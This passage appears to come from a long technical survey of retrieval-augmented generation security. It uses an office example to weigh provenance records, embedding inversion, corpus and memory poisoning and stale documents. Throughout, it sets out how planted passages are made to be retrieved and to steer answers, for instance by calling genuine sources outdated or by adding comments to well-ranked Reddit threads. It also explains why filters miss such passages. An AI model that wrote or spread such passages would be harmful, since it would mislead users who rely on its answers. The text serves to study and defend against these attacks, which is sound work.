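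This makes repetition look like confirmation. Suppose the assistant believed D and passed its claim to Ben, who put it in a project plan. A later search finds an email from outside, a message from Ana and a plan by Ben, all giving the same terms. A person or program that counts sources would see three against the one contract, although all three go back to D. RAGShield, which compares figures across sources, treats two sources as independent if they reached the corpus through different publication channels. That may suit government publications, where several official channels repeat one agency's decision. In an office, an email and a project plan are also different channels, but both may have the same unreliable origin.

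Only a record of what each text derives from can prevent this. ContextNest has a field for it. As a further precaution, content that an agent fetches from live services lasts by default only for the session. An organisation can also have the software keep this content in a staging area, with its source, a timestamp and a hash. Ordinary searches outside that session do not return staged content unless it is specifically requested. The software deletes staged content after a set period, 30 days by default, unless a person promotes it to a permanent document, which then carries a reference to its origin.

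The same approach would suit a model's own answers, but its weak point is that the label can be lost. If Ben copies a sentence from the assistant's answer into a new file by hand, no software records where he got it.

### The index is a second copy

An index usually contains the text of every passage, so whoever steals it can read the text. Removing or encrypting the text does not fully solve the problem, because an attacker with the same embedding model can try to reconstruct the text from the remaining embeddings, which is called embedding inversion. The attacker embeds a candidate sentence, measures how close it comes to the stolen embedding, changes some words and tries again. A model trained on many pairs of texts and embeddings can supply a good first guess and improve it in the same way.

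How well the attack works depends on the length of the passage, the embedding model and what the attacker already knows. A standard contract in which only the payment period is unknown would be an easy case. The attacker could embed the contract once with each plausible period and compare the results with the stored embedding. The results would be very close together, but an exact match would still stand out unless the system had rounded the embeddings or added noise to them.

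The index therefore needs the same protection as the documents. The same access restrictions should apply to the index and its backups, and when a document is deleted, its data must be deleted from the index too. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that an embedding can leak information through its nearest neighbours, so even someone who can only run searches may learn something about the index's contents.

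Many organisations have an outside company host the index. *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a provider could learn about the corpus from the index and about the users from their queries. It could also change the search results without the customer noticing. Checking a hash of each document would not reveal that a provider had returned genuine passages but withheld the most relevant one.

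Cryptographers have begun to address this. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing all the data behind it. The proof works with a common type of index that groups embeddings into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest to the question. It shows that the provider chose the clusters, scored every passage in them and made the final selection correctly, using the version of the index it had promised to use. If D was already in that version, the proof will confirm that the provider retrieved D correctly.

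### Systems that record or check provenance

In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that begin at the corpus, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers mainly protect it. Even that count overstates the protection, because two of the four, RAG-Forensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible for it, which helps only after something has gone wrong. However, the survey counts each paper only once, so the four exclude defences that protect the corpus but act mainly at a later stage. RAGShield, for example, checks signatures as material enters the corpus, but the survey lists it among the defences that act after retrieval.

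The remaining two of the four are D-RAG and *Proof-Carrying Answers*, both from 2025. D-RAG uses a blockchain for provenance and access control. A blockchain is a hash chain with copies held by many parties, so an attacker who rewrites one copy does not change the others. This addresses the weakness of a chain stored by a single organisation. *Proof-Carrying Answers* attaches cryptographic evidence of origin to the path from the retrieved passages to the answer. The survey describes each in half a sentence and reports no test results, so it offers no basis for judging how well either works. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025), a design study, proposes something similar for regulated industries, with a cryptographic anchor for every cited source and a receipt that auditors can check.

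**ContextNest** is more developed, and its software is public. The first author's company, PromptOwl, maintains it. Besides the hash chains, ContextNest records an author, a status and a version for every document, and agents receive only published documents. In governed mode, authors cannot approve their own work, even if they have the right to approve other people's. That rule would stop one dishonest employee from publishing an altered contract, though two could still do it together. In the default mode, the software approves new documents automatically. Sulpovar and colleagues state that the system does not protect against a reviewer who approves misinformation.

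In the first of their two experiments, they asked 30 questions of a collection that contained both outdated and current versions. Answers based on ContextNest's selection passed 97% of the time, compared with 90% to 93% for BM25 keyword search, a difference of one or two answers. ContextNest also needed about a third as much input text.

In the second experiment, they repeated each of 50 questions on a collection of 1,060 artificial documents. ContextNest and BM25 returned the same documents every time. An embedding search with realistic settings gave varying results for 80% of the questions, and on average two runs of the same question shared only 61% of the documents that appeared in either. Anyone investigating a bad answer therefore can't rely on repeating such a search to find the documents the model received.

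Neither experiment involved tampering with a document, so neither tested the hash chains. This gap matters less than it would for most defences, because the strength of SHA-256 is well established. It is still unknown whether people will keep the records complete, and a laboratory test would not settle that.

**RAGShield** is meant to stop insiders whose signatures are valid. It rejects unsigned documents, then examines the numbers in those it admits, because Patil finds that defences based on embeddings barely detect a changed number. In one test, Patil made 174 such changes to passages in the style of government documents and compared the embeddings before and after. Raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means identical. A filter that flagged any shift of 0.05 or more would have caught none of the 174 changes.

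Patil also gives a proof that this must happen, but the proof assumes that changing a number affects only the model's representation of that number. In current embedding models, the representation of each word also depends on the words around it, so the proof does not strictly apply to them, though the measurements do not rely on it.

RAGShield uses fixed patterns to extract each amount or percentage together with what it refers to, and stores these in a register. It compares each new figure with the values other sources give for the same item, and blocks the passage if such values exist but none agrees. It also keeps a calendar of when official figures normally change. For example, American tax amounts change on 1 January, so it flags a new amount in May.

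For the main test, Patil took 2,742 passages from five publications of the US tax authority and created 430 altered figures, most of them off by $1 to $1,000. RAGShield caught all of them, while a filter based on embeddings missed 81.6%. But Patil altered only figures that at least two passages confirmed, which was true of 86 of the 199 kinds of figure in the register. If an insider edited one of the other 113 in place, there would be no second source to compare it with, and only a check against the calendar could catch the change.

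The test for false alarms was also too easy. It used 100 general passages in which the software found no government figures, so the comparison never ran. The test therefore can't measure how often RAGShield blocks a correct figure that disagrees with an outdated page, which an agency would want to know.

Patil tested attackers who know how the system works, which few papers on defences do. Detection fell to 69.1% because the extraction patterns did not recognise some ways of presenting a figure. Whenever they recognised a figure, the comparison caught the change. Patil also corrupted the register in advance. RAGShield still detected 83% of the changes with up to a third of the register corrupted, but only 45.8% with all of it corrupted. The larger obstacle for Ana's company is probably that a payment period often appears in just one contract, so there is nothing to compare it with.

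## What can planted material do, and which defences hold?

The outsider's email, D, would be corpus poisoning if someone wrote it so that Ana's assistant would find it and pass on false payment terms.

### The two conditions for success

A planted passage works only if the system retrieves it for the attacker's target question and the passage, once in the context, leads the model to the attacker's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived these two conditions in *PoisonedRAG* and built an attack around them.

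The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will rank very high in the search but gives the model no answer to adopt, while a persuasive false article may not rank high enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each planted text two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to make the false claim. On Natural Questions, a public set of questions answered from Wikipedia, texts that only repeated the question produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time, texts with only the false claim 69%, and texts with both parts 97%. On HotpotQA, another public question set, the false claim alone always worked because it already resembled the question closely enough. An ordinary-looking email such as D may therefore need no special wording to be retrieved.

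The attacker's objective can be written as a formula. Let *D* be the corpus, *Γ* the planted texts, *Q₁* to *Q_M* the questions the attacker has chosen, and *R₁* to *R_M* the wrong answers the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the *Γ* that maximises

*(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]*

The bracket is 1 if the model gives the chosen answer after reading the top *k* passages from the combined corpus, and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of questions on which the attack succeeds.

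### Five passages among millions

Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a few texts to the corpus and knows the questions in advance. The attacker can't read the corpus or use the system's language model, and in the harder version of the test can't access the embedding model either. An attacker could add texts to an office mailbox by sending emails, or to Wikipedia by editing pages. The researchers cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

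The attacker must know the question in advance, but not its exact wording. When a language model rephrased each question before the search, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%.

The main test used 100 questions from each of three public datasets, whose corpora hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. The researchers planted five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 91% to 99% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Before the attack, it had answered 70% to 83% correctly. Software counted the attack as successful whenever the chosen wrong answer appeared in the output. Checking by hand gave similar rates, although for GPT-4 on Natural Questions the rate was 92% by hand and 97% by software.

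The attack was easier than "five planted texts among millions" suggests, because the system retrieved only five passages per question. The planted texts took nearly all of those places, so the model received hardly any genuine text. When the system retrieved 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, the success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. The number of genuine passages in the context therefore matters much more than the size of the corpus. On a copy of Wikipedia with 21 million passages, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset. An agent that could search several times before answering did better than the simple system, but still gave the attacker's answer 52% to 72% of the time.

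The attack is also hard to detect by monitoring overall accuracy. The researchers asked the poisoned system 1,000 other questions. When the attacker had no access to the embedding model, the system retrieved planted texts for 0.3% of these questions, and the texts changed none of the answers.

### One document that calls the others outdated

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, consider planting five texts per question unrealistic because it takes a lot of resources and is more likely to attract attention, so they allow the attacker only one. That text often competes with only a few genuine passages. In a sample of 50 questions, most had fewer than three passages supporting the correct answer among the top five retrieved.

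The CorruptRAG attack plants text that mentions the correct answer, attributes it to outdated sources, and presents the attacker's answer as the latest information. The genuine passages then seem to support the planted text, because they contain the answer it describes as outdated. The attacker must know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

This explains why D is dangerous. An assistant should prefer new terms to old ones, and a genuine amendment would also say that the contract's terms no longer apply. A system that rejected every such message would keep quoting expired contracts. The claim needs checking against a separate source, such as a dated amendment in the contracts folder.

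Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, go further by turning the claim into a story. Their planted document acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names institutions that supposedly accept the new one. They compared this attack with earlier ones, allowing each attack one planted document per question.

| Attack | Planted texts per question | Language models | Success rate |
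|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, original test | five | PaLM 2 | 91–99% |
| PoisonedRAG, tested by Zhang, Chen and colleagues | one | four GPT models | 52–83% |
| CorruptRAG, original test | one | four GPT models | 84–98% |
| CorruptRAG, tested by Lu and colleagues | one | four small open models | 28–77% |
| ToxicRAG | one | four small open models | 61–91% |

The first two rows give results for the version of PoisonedRAG in which the attacker has no access to the embedding model. The two rows for CorruptRAG show how much success rates depend on the test. The attack succeeded much less often when other researchers tested it with different models and corpora and a different way of judging success.

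The ToxicRAG test has serious weaknesses, most of which Lu and colleagues acknowledge. For Natural Questions, the corpus contained only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted documents. As a result, nearly half of the retrieved passages were planted, most of them for other questions. Each figure comes from a single run, the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions, and one model both wrote the planted documents and judged whether they had worked. The researchers tested no defences. The results support the narrower conclusion that a coherent false story can mislead small models, but they are weak evidence about a company with a large corpus.

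On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first in the search results for 90% of the questions under PoisonedRAG but only 47% under ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded at least about twice as often. Once a planted document is among the retrieved passages, its content seems to matter more than its rank, though the test did not isolate the cause.

### Comments on pages that anyone can edit

A deep-research agent answers a question by running many web searches and writing a long report with citations. An attacker can't predict its searches and would struggle to get a new page to the top of the results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that it is easier to add a comment to a page that already ranks well.

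To check whether such pages exist, they first put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software, to three openly available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Sites where users post content, mainly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions, and one retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

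The researchers then simulated the attack without posting anything. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the excerpt from one page, recommending an invented product or business. In the notation of the paper, *E* means that the agent received the altered excerpt and *M* that its report mentioned the invented name. No report mentioned the name without *E*, so

*Pr[M] = Pr[E] · Pr[M | E]*

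Across the three agents, the altered page turned up in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of the reports from those runs mentioned the invented name. The attack therefore succeeded in 22% to 37% of all reports. For Co-STORM, the two rates were 60.6% and 50.6%, so the attack succeeded in about 31% of its reports.

Longer pages gave only partial protection. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three of them. These words made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, but the invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports. Results also varied by topic. STORM mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service every time it retrieved the altered page, but it never mentioned an invented cryptocurrency. Each topic had few runs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

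All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant posting falsehoods on the live web. Instead, they counted citations in the agents' reports and found that user-generated pages made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% from OpenAI Deep Research. An agent may read pages that it does not cite, so these figures are lower limits on how much user-generated content it retrieves. They don't show how either product would respond to a planted comment.

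There is less evidence about deliberate manipulation of live AI search. After an early version of the study became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already posting material meant to influence AI answers, and changed their moderation in response. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov then simulated such an attack on 460 questions about supplements. Co-STORM mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

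They also cite a *Wired* report from October 2025 about chatbots repeating sanctioned Russian propaganda, and a *New York Times* report from February 2026 about brands trying to influence what chatbots recommend. These reports show that people are trying to influence chatbots' answers, but not how often a planted comment changes the answer of a commercial product. A comment can also affect an answer without an attacker, as when Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

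### Planted memories

An attacker can also target the notes an agent saves for later tasks. Xu and colleagues list three such attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, which plant records that affect what the agent later retrieves, plans or does.

If Ana's assistant reads D and saves the note "payment terms have changed", the false claim remains in the note even after Ana deletes the email. The note may turn up when Ben asks about a different supplier, and it may look more trustworthy than D did, because the assistant wrote it.

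### Filters for suspicious passages

A filter examines the retrieved passages and removes suspicious ones before they reach the model. One common signal is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Earlier attacks produced strings of odd characters that ranked highly in searches. These strings have high perplexity, but passages written by a language model usually don't.

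Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity threshold strict enough to catch most of their planted texts would also have removed a large share of genuine ones. The result was worse in the deep-research study, where 300 planted excerpts had slightly lower perplexity than 300 genuine ones of similar length. People on forums make typing errors and leave sentences unfinished, while a language model writes smoothly, so a filter that removed the texts with the highest perplexity would tend to delete genuine comments and keep planted ones.

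Removing duplicates did not help against PoisonedRAG either, because the language model worded each text differently. Filters for injected instructions miss this kind of attack because it contains no instruction. In tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a language model used as a detector caught 95% of planted texts that gave an explicit command, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's. It also flagged 20% of the clean texts in the CorruptRAG test.

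Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a signal that suits fluent text better. A planted passage has to resemble the question and also push a particular answer, so it tends to be full of words related to both. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each passage alone. It then computes

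*density = (occurrences in the passage of words related to the question or that answer) / (number of different words in the passage)*

and removes passages whose density reaches a threshold. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines density with perplexity and other signals in a small trained classifier.

The filters removed almost all of PoisonedRAG's effect. With three GPT models, they cut the attack's success rate from 82–94% to 2–9%. Even without planted texts, the systems gave the attacker's chosen answer 1–9% of the time through ordinary error.

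The filters also removed some useful passages. GPT-3.5 answered 83.1% of Natural Questions correctly with a clean corpus. With a poisoned corpus, it answered 75.6% correctly using FilterRAG and 81.1% using ML-FilterRAG. In tests with GPT-4 on MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate from 9% to 5%, but also reduced correct answers from 84% to 62.4%. Useful passages can be dense too. For example, a short contract clause that directly answers Ana's question about payment terms contains little besides the question's words and the answer.

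The test conditions were also narrow. Edemacu and colleagues arranged for each search to return two planted and two genuine passages, then passed at most two on to the model. They tested only the PoisonedRAG attack and trained ML-FilterRAG on planted texts made to resemble PoisonedRAG's. So the results don't show how well the filters would work against a long story like ToxicRAG's, in which the words of the question and answer may be more spread out.

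Checking the finished answer is no easier. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov compared each poisoned report with the same agent's clean report on the same question. On average, the two were more alike than clean reports on different questions about the same topic. The attack adds one recommendation to a long report and leaves most of the rest unchanged, so a check for unusual reports has little to detect.

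### Giving some sources more weight

A system can judge a passage by its source instead of its wording. For Ana, the signed contract should count for more than an email from a stranger, however well the email fits her question. The attacker would then have to alter a file in the contracts folder, which is much harder than sending an email. Signatures and source records help establish which file deserves that weight, but the company still has to decide which sources have authority over which facts.

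The simplest form of weighting is to exclude a source altogether. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight sites with user-generated content for Co-STORM. This stops attacks through those sites, but the average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2 because the agent did not search for replacements. The researchers describe this as a loss of quality, though a grading model's average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a scale of 1 to 5. They suspect that this score doesn't capture the value of first-hand experience, which people often look for on Reddit. Whether blocking is acceptable therefore depends on the topic, since it hurts someone looking for restaurant recommendations more than someone checking a tax deadline.

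A defence can also weight documents by their search ranking. ReliabilityRAG, a 2025 defence designed for web search, looks for a group of retrieved documents that do not contradict one another and favours higher-ranked ones. Using the ranking makes sense if the search engine ranks pages partly by signs of reliability that an attacker can't easily fake.

In an office index that ranks only by similarity to the question, a high rank is not evidence of reliability. PoisonedRAG's texts often came first because they were designed to resemble the question. Even on the web, an attacker who comments on a popular Reddit thread benefits from the thread's existing rank. A system that assigns one weight to the whole page can't distinguish the comment from the discussion around it.

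### Answering from each passage separately

CorruptRAG works because the model reads the planted text together with the passages it labels as outdated. A system can prevent this by having the model answer the question separately from each passage and then combining the answers. The planted text can still produce a false answer, but it can't affect the answers from the other passages.

The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages. Six support the right answer, two support the same wrong answer, and two are irrelevant. An attacker then corrupts some of the six so that they support the wrong answer.

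| Supporting passages corrupted | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 2 | right |
| one | 5 | 3 | right |
| two | 4 | 4 | tie |
| three | 3 | 5 | wrong |

Each corrupted supporter removes one vote from the right answer and adds one to the wrong answer, so the lead shrinks by two. If *r* passages support the right answer and *w* the wrong one, the vote is safe against any *c* corrupted passages as long as

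*r − w > 2c*

Here the lead is four, so the vote is safe against one corrupted passage but not two. Corrupting a silent passage does less damage because it reduces the lead by only one.

This guarantee covers anything the attacker might write, even with full knowledge of the vote. It assumes only that the other passages still produce the same answers. But the system can't calculate the guarantee from the votes alone while it is running, because they show that one answer leads by four but not which answer is right.

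RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the same idea to answers that are harder to count. If one passage produces "within 30 days" and another "30 days after the invoice", an exact vote would treat them as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that appear in enough of them, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords. Another version combines the model's predictions for each next word.

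Its certificate also differs from the simple condition above. For a test question with a known correct answer, the method assumes a maximum number of corrupted passages and considers every effect they could have on the combination step. The keyword version, for instance, works out which sets of keywords could remain after an attack. The question is certified only if the final answer would be correct in every case. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that are certified, so it is a guaranteed minimum for those tested, whereas the success rates in the attack papers cover only the attacks that somebody tried.

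With one corrupted passage among ten, RobustRAG's certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 31% to 38% on open ones. Multiple-choice questions are easier to certify because they have few possible answers, so it is clear whether the separate answers agree. On open questions, different wordings split the support for an answer, and the final step of writing the answer can introduce errors. RobustRAG may still answer a question correctly under a real attack even if the question fails certification, because the certificate assumes the worst case.

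Voting among retrieved passages fails once most of them are planted. PoisonedRAG filled nearly all of the top five places, so a vote would have confirmed the false answer almost unanimously. Retrieving ten passages would leave room for only five genuine ones, and even if all five supported the right answer, the vote would be tied. The attacker can then plant more texts, which is easy if anyone can add to the corpus.

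An operator can limit this by counting each independent source once, however many passages it supplies. Five emails from the same sender would then count once. The operator needs records of where each passage came from, and an attacker may still use several accounts.

Voting has drawbacks even without an attacker. With ten passages, the model has to run at least ten times. Answering from each passage separately also fails when the correct answer depends on combining passages, as when one passage contains an exception and the next says when the exception ends.

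In Ana's case, there may be no majority, because the current contract A, last year's contract B and the email D each give different terms, and each answer gets one vote. If copies of B are still in several project folders, its outdated terms may get the most votes. The system has to identify A as the contract that governs the transaction, which it can't do by counting passages.

### Attackers who know the defence

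A defence can look effective because researchers tested it only against an attack designed before the defence existed. One example is a strengthened form of retrieving more text, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues call correct knowledge expansion. On Natural Questions, with one planted text, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%. It reduced the success rates of the two versions of CorruptRAG, which don't depend on outnumbering the genuine passages, only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%.

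FilterRAG's results have the same limitation. The texts it removed so successfully came from an attack whose designers had no reason to keep the texts' density low, but an attacker who knew about the filter would. Lowering the density might make the texts harder to retrieve or less convincing, in which case the filter would still be useful, but Edemacu and colleagues did not test this.

Patil tested RAGShield against attackers who knew how it worked, and it caught fewer of their changes. RobustRAG's certificate covers every possible text an attacker could plant, up to a set number of passages, so knowing the method doesn't help an attacker who stays within that limit. An attacker can still try to plant more passages than the limit allows.

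Researchers have also paid too little attention to attackers who don't choose their questions in advance. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of the 64 attacks have targets wider than a fixed list of questions or records, such as any future question about a company or topic. Only 2 of the 56 defences address such targets. A test that uses the same 100 questions for the attack and the defence would not show whether one planted comment about a supplier could also affect questions asked next month.

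## Was the material still current when it was used?

B, last year's contract, could pass every check described so far. Both sides signed it, nobody has altered it, and no attacker planted it. But its payment terms for Ana's supplier are no longer correct, because A has replaced it.

### Four times

Whether a passage is current depends on four times, which software easily confuses:

- the period for which the statement holds
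- the time when somebody published or signed the document
- the time when the software last copied it into the index
- the time when the system used it

Suppose Ana makes her request on 8 October.

| | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 15 December last year | 10 December the year before |
| Holds | from 1 January this year | 1 January to 31 December last year |
| Last indexed | 2 January | 7 October, after Ben moved the file |
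| Used | 8 October | 8 October |

A system that preferred recently indexed material would choose contract B, because its index copy is only one day old, even though its terms ended nine months ago. The copy of A is nine months old but still usable, as long as nobody has edited the file since. Choosing the most recently signed contract would work here, but it would fail in December if the parties had already signed next year's contract. And if Ana asks about an invoice from last November, B is the right contract to quote. A document therefore has to be valid on the date the question concerns, which is usually the day someone asks it.

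Sulpovar and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent retrieves an archived version of a company's risk policy, which the company replaced a year earlier, and uses it to approve a vendor. Both versions are in the same index, with nothing to distinguish them.

### How long a copy matches its source

If software re-indexes documents on a schedule, some of its copies will be outdated at any given moment. Builders of web search engines met this problem early, and Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, calculated its size. Suppose a source changes at random, on average λ times a day, and the software copies it every *T* days. The probability that nothing has changed *t* days after copying is *e^(−λt)*. Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the copy matches its source:

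*(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)*

If a source changes once every 30 days on average, the indexed copy matches it about 98% of the time with daily indexing, 89% with weekly indexing and 63% with monthly indexing. Indexing every two weeks is enough to reach 80%, but reaching 99% requires indexing roughly every 14 hours.

The formula assumes that documents change independently and at a constant rate, and that they are copied at regular intervals. Irregular copying lowers the weekly figure, which falls from 89% to 81% for the same amount of work if the software picks documents at random instead of in a fixed order. Cho and Garcia-Molina checked their analysis against more than four months of data from 270 websites and found that the assumption of random changes fit real web pages well.

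Office documents probably fit less well, because contracts tend to change at the turn of the year, and someone may save a draft ten times in an afternoon and then never touch it again. The formula also covers only whether the copy matches its source, which is one part of freshness. Nobody will edit B again, so the indexed copy of B will match its source indefinitely.

### What outdated passages do to answers

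In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to a current passage paired with an outdated one. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, used software to find sentences in which a fact had changed, and generated 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They used 10,000 of these in their tests. In the prompt, they gave three open models the current date and the date of each passage, and instructed them to prioritise the most recent information.

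In the table below, the model always received four passages, one with the current answer. The other three were either all irrelevant, or two irrelevant and one outdated. In the remaining cases, the model declined to answer.

| Model | Correct, none outdated | Wrong, none outdated | Correct, one outdated | Wrong, one outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7% | 4.6% | 80.8% | 14.6% |
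| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 5.2% | 68.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.2% | 4.1% | 53.7% | 19.9% |

A single outdated passage made wrong answers three to five times as common, even though the right answer was in the context and every passage had a date. The effect of passage order depended on the model. Given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 70B was right 90% of the time with the newer one first and 75% with the older one first. Qwen was right 42% of the time with the newer one first and 70% with the older one first.

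The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that their outdated passages closely resembled the current ones because they were earlier versions of the same articles. They note that outdated material on the web is more varied. Two successive contracts with one supplier resemble each other in the same way as the test passages, so the test is fairly close to Ana's case.

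An outdated document can also override what a model already knows. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 rules and recommendations in medicine, law, software and platform policy that official sources had later reversed. They gave each model one genuine but outdated document per question, and counted only the questions it had answered correctly without documents. With about 50 questions per model, 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

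The higher figures are partly due to the models following the prompt's instructions. But builders have a good reason to give such an instruction, because it lets a current document correct an outdated model. In matched tests, models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time. Newer models are also vulnerable. One outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. Ana's assistant has even less basis for rejecting an outdated document, because it never learned her contract's terms in training.

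To find information that would help, Ahmed and colleagues showed four open models the old document twice for each of 50 reversals, changing only the supposed date of the question. The document was still valid on one date but not on the other. With dates alone, the models seldom changed their answers. When the prompt also stated when the document's advice stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 70B switched in 47 when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. The two smaller models improved less.

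The researchers also examined the two large models by copying internal states between prompts. They took a model's internal state where the question's date appeared in the prompt with a valid document, and copied it into the prompt where the document was outdated. This moved the model's preference back towards the old answer. Copying the state at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect. The models were therefore comparing the question's date with the end of the document's validity, but they could do this reliably only when given the end date. The test offered just two answers, so free-form answers may be less reliable.

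### Do models favour newer dates?

Language models can give dates too much weight when reranking passages. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) took pairs of passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant and asked four open models which was more relevant. They then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. Each model reversed its choice in an average of 9% to 25% of pairs, depending on the model. The researchers did not test the same date on both passages, so some reversals may come from the added text rather than the dates.

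In a second test, seven models reordered lists of 100 passages to which researchers had added false dates, from 1926 at the top to 2025 at the bottom. After reordering, the top ten passages were 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, and the largest move by any single passage was 95 places. This shift was partly due to the test's design, because the top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved in had to be newer. Most passages moved only a few places, and the larger models were generally steadier. The bias therefore looks real but moderate, at least in these models, all from 2024 or earlier.

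Even a moderate preference for newer material matters because dates are easy to change. Fang and colleagues note that website owners can reset a "last updated" date by fixing a typo, and an attacker who claims that true information is outdated can put today's date on that claim.

Some builders favour new material deliberately. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses this score for questions that call for recent information:

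*score = 0.7 · similarity + 0.3 · 0.5^(age in days / 14)*

The second term halves every 14 days. Suppose A has a similarity of 0.90 to Ana's question and D, yesterday's email from an outsider, has 0.60. A is 297 days old, so its second term is almost zero and it scores 0.63. D scores 0.42 + 0.29 = 0.71 and ranks first. A two-week half-life may suit news, but it penalises a contract for having been in force for months.

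Slower decay reduces the penalty on older documents but doesn't remove the problem. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tests a method that multiplies relevance by *2^(−(age/365)²)*. If age is measured from the day of Ana's request, A would keep 63% of its score, but with the same similarities D would still lead by 0.60 to 0.57. The method gives undated documents the average weight of the dated ones, which is a guess about their age.

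Ouyang and colleagues found that, without a penalty for age, their search engine returned the outdated document among the first five results for 88% of the questions. Adding the penalty reduced this to 50%, but it also reduced the share of questions for which the current document appeared, from 87% to 70%. Ahmed and colleagues had a better result with a reranker that combined relevance and date. When the dates were accurate, it reduced the share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small without dates, and wrong dates could favour the outdated documents.

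### Deleted files and withdrawn permissions

An outdated payment term misleads the person who asked, but an outdated permission can disclose a document to someone who is no longer allowed to read it. Suppose the software copies permissions into the index every Sunday, and the company withdraws Ben's access to C, the memo on margins, on Monday morning. Ben can still question the assistant about C for almost a week. A builder can judge facts by the average share that are current, such as 98%, but for permissions the longest possible delay matters more, because someone who knows about the delay can exploit it.

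An ordinary update that looks only for files with a new modification date may miss a withdrawn permission, because the file's text has not changed. It will also miss a deleted file, because there is no longer a file to examine. To catch both, the software has to compare the complete list of files and permissions with the index. Even then, copies may survive in backups, stored search results and the assistant's own notes, including copies the law requires the company to delete.

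Lasso (2025), a company that sells security for AI systems, found that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could return material from one of Lasso's own private repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*, Lasso had mistakenly left the repository public briefly, but long enough for Microsoft's search engine Bing to index it. Anyone who later went to the page on GitHub got a "not found" error, but Copilot could still use Bing's copy.

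Lasso then searched for other repositories that had once been public. It reported more than 20,000 whose contents were still accessible, affecting over 16,000 organisations, and more than 300 exposed passwords, keys and similar secrets. These are Lasso's own counts, and it had a commercial interest in the finding. Bing had copied the material while it was public, and the copies stayed accessible after the owners closed the repositories. Lasso's announcement calls the repositories private, which may wrongly suggest a break-in.

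Lasso notified Microsoft in November 2024, and in January 2025 Microsoft restricted public access to Bing's stored pages. Restricting access does not delete copies that others have already made, so an organisation that has exposed a key should cancel it to make any remaining copies useless.

### Keeping the material current

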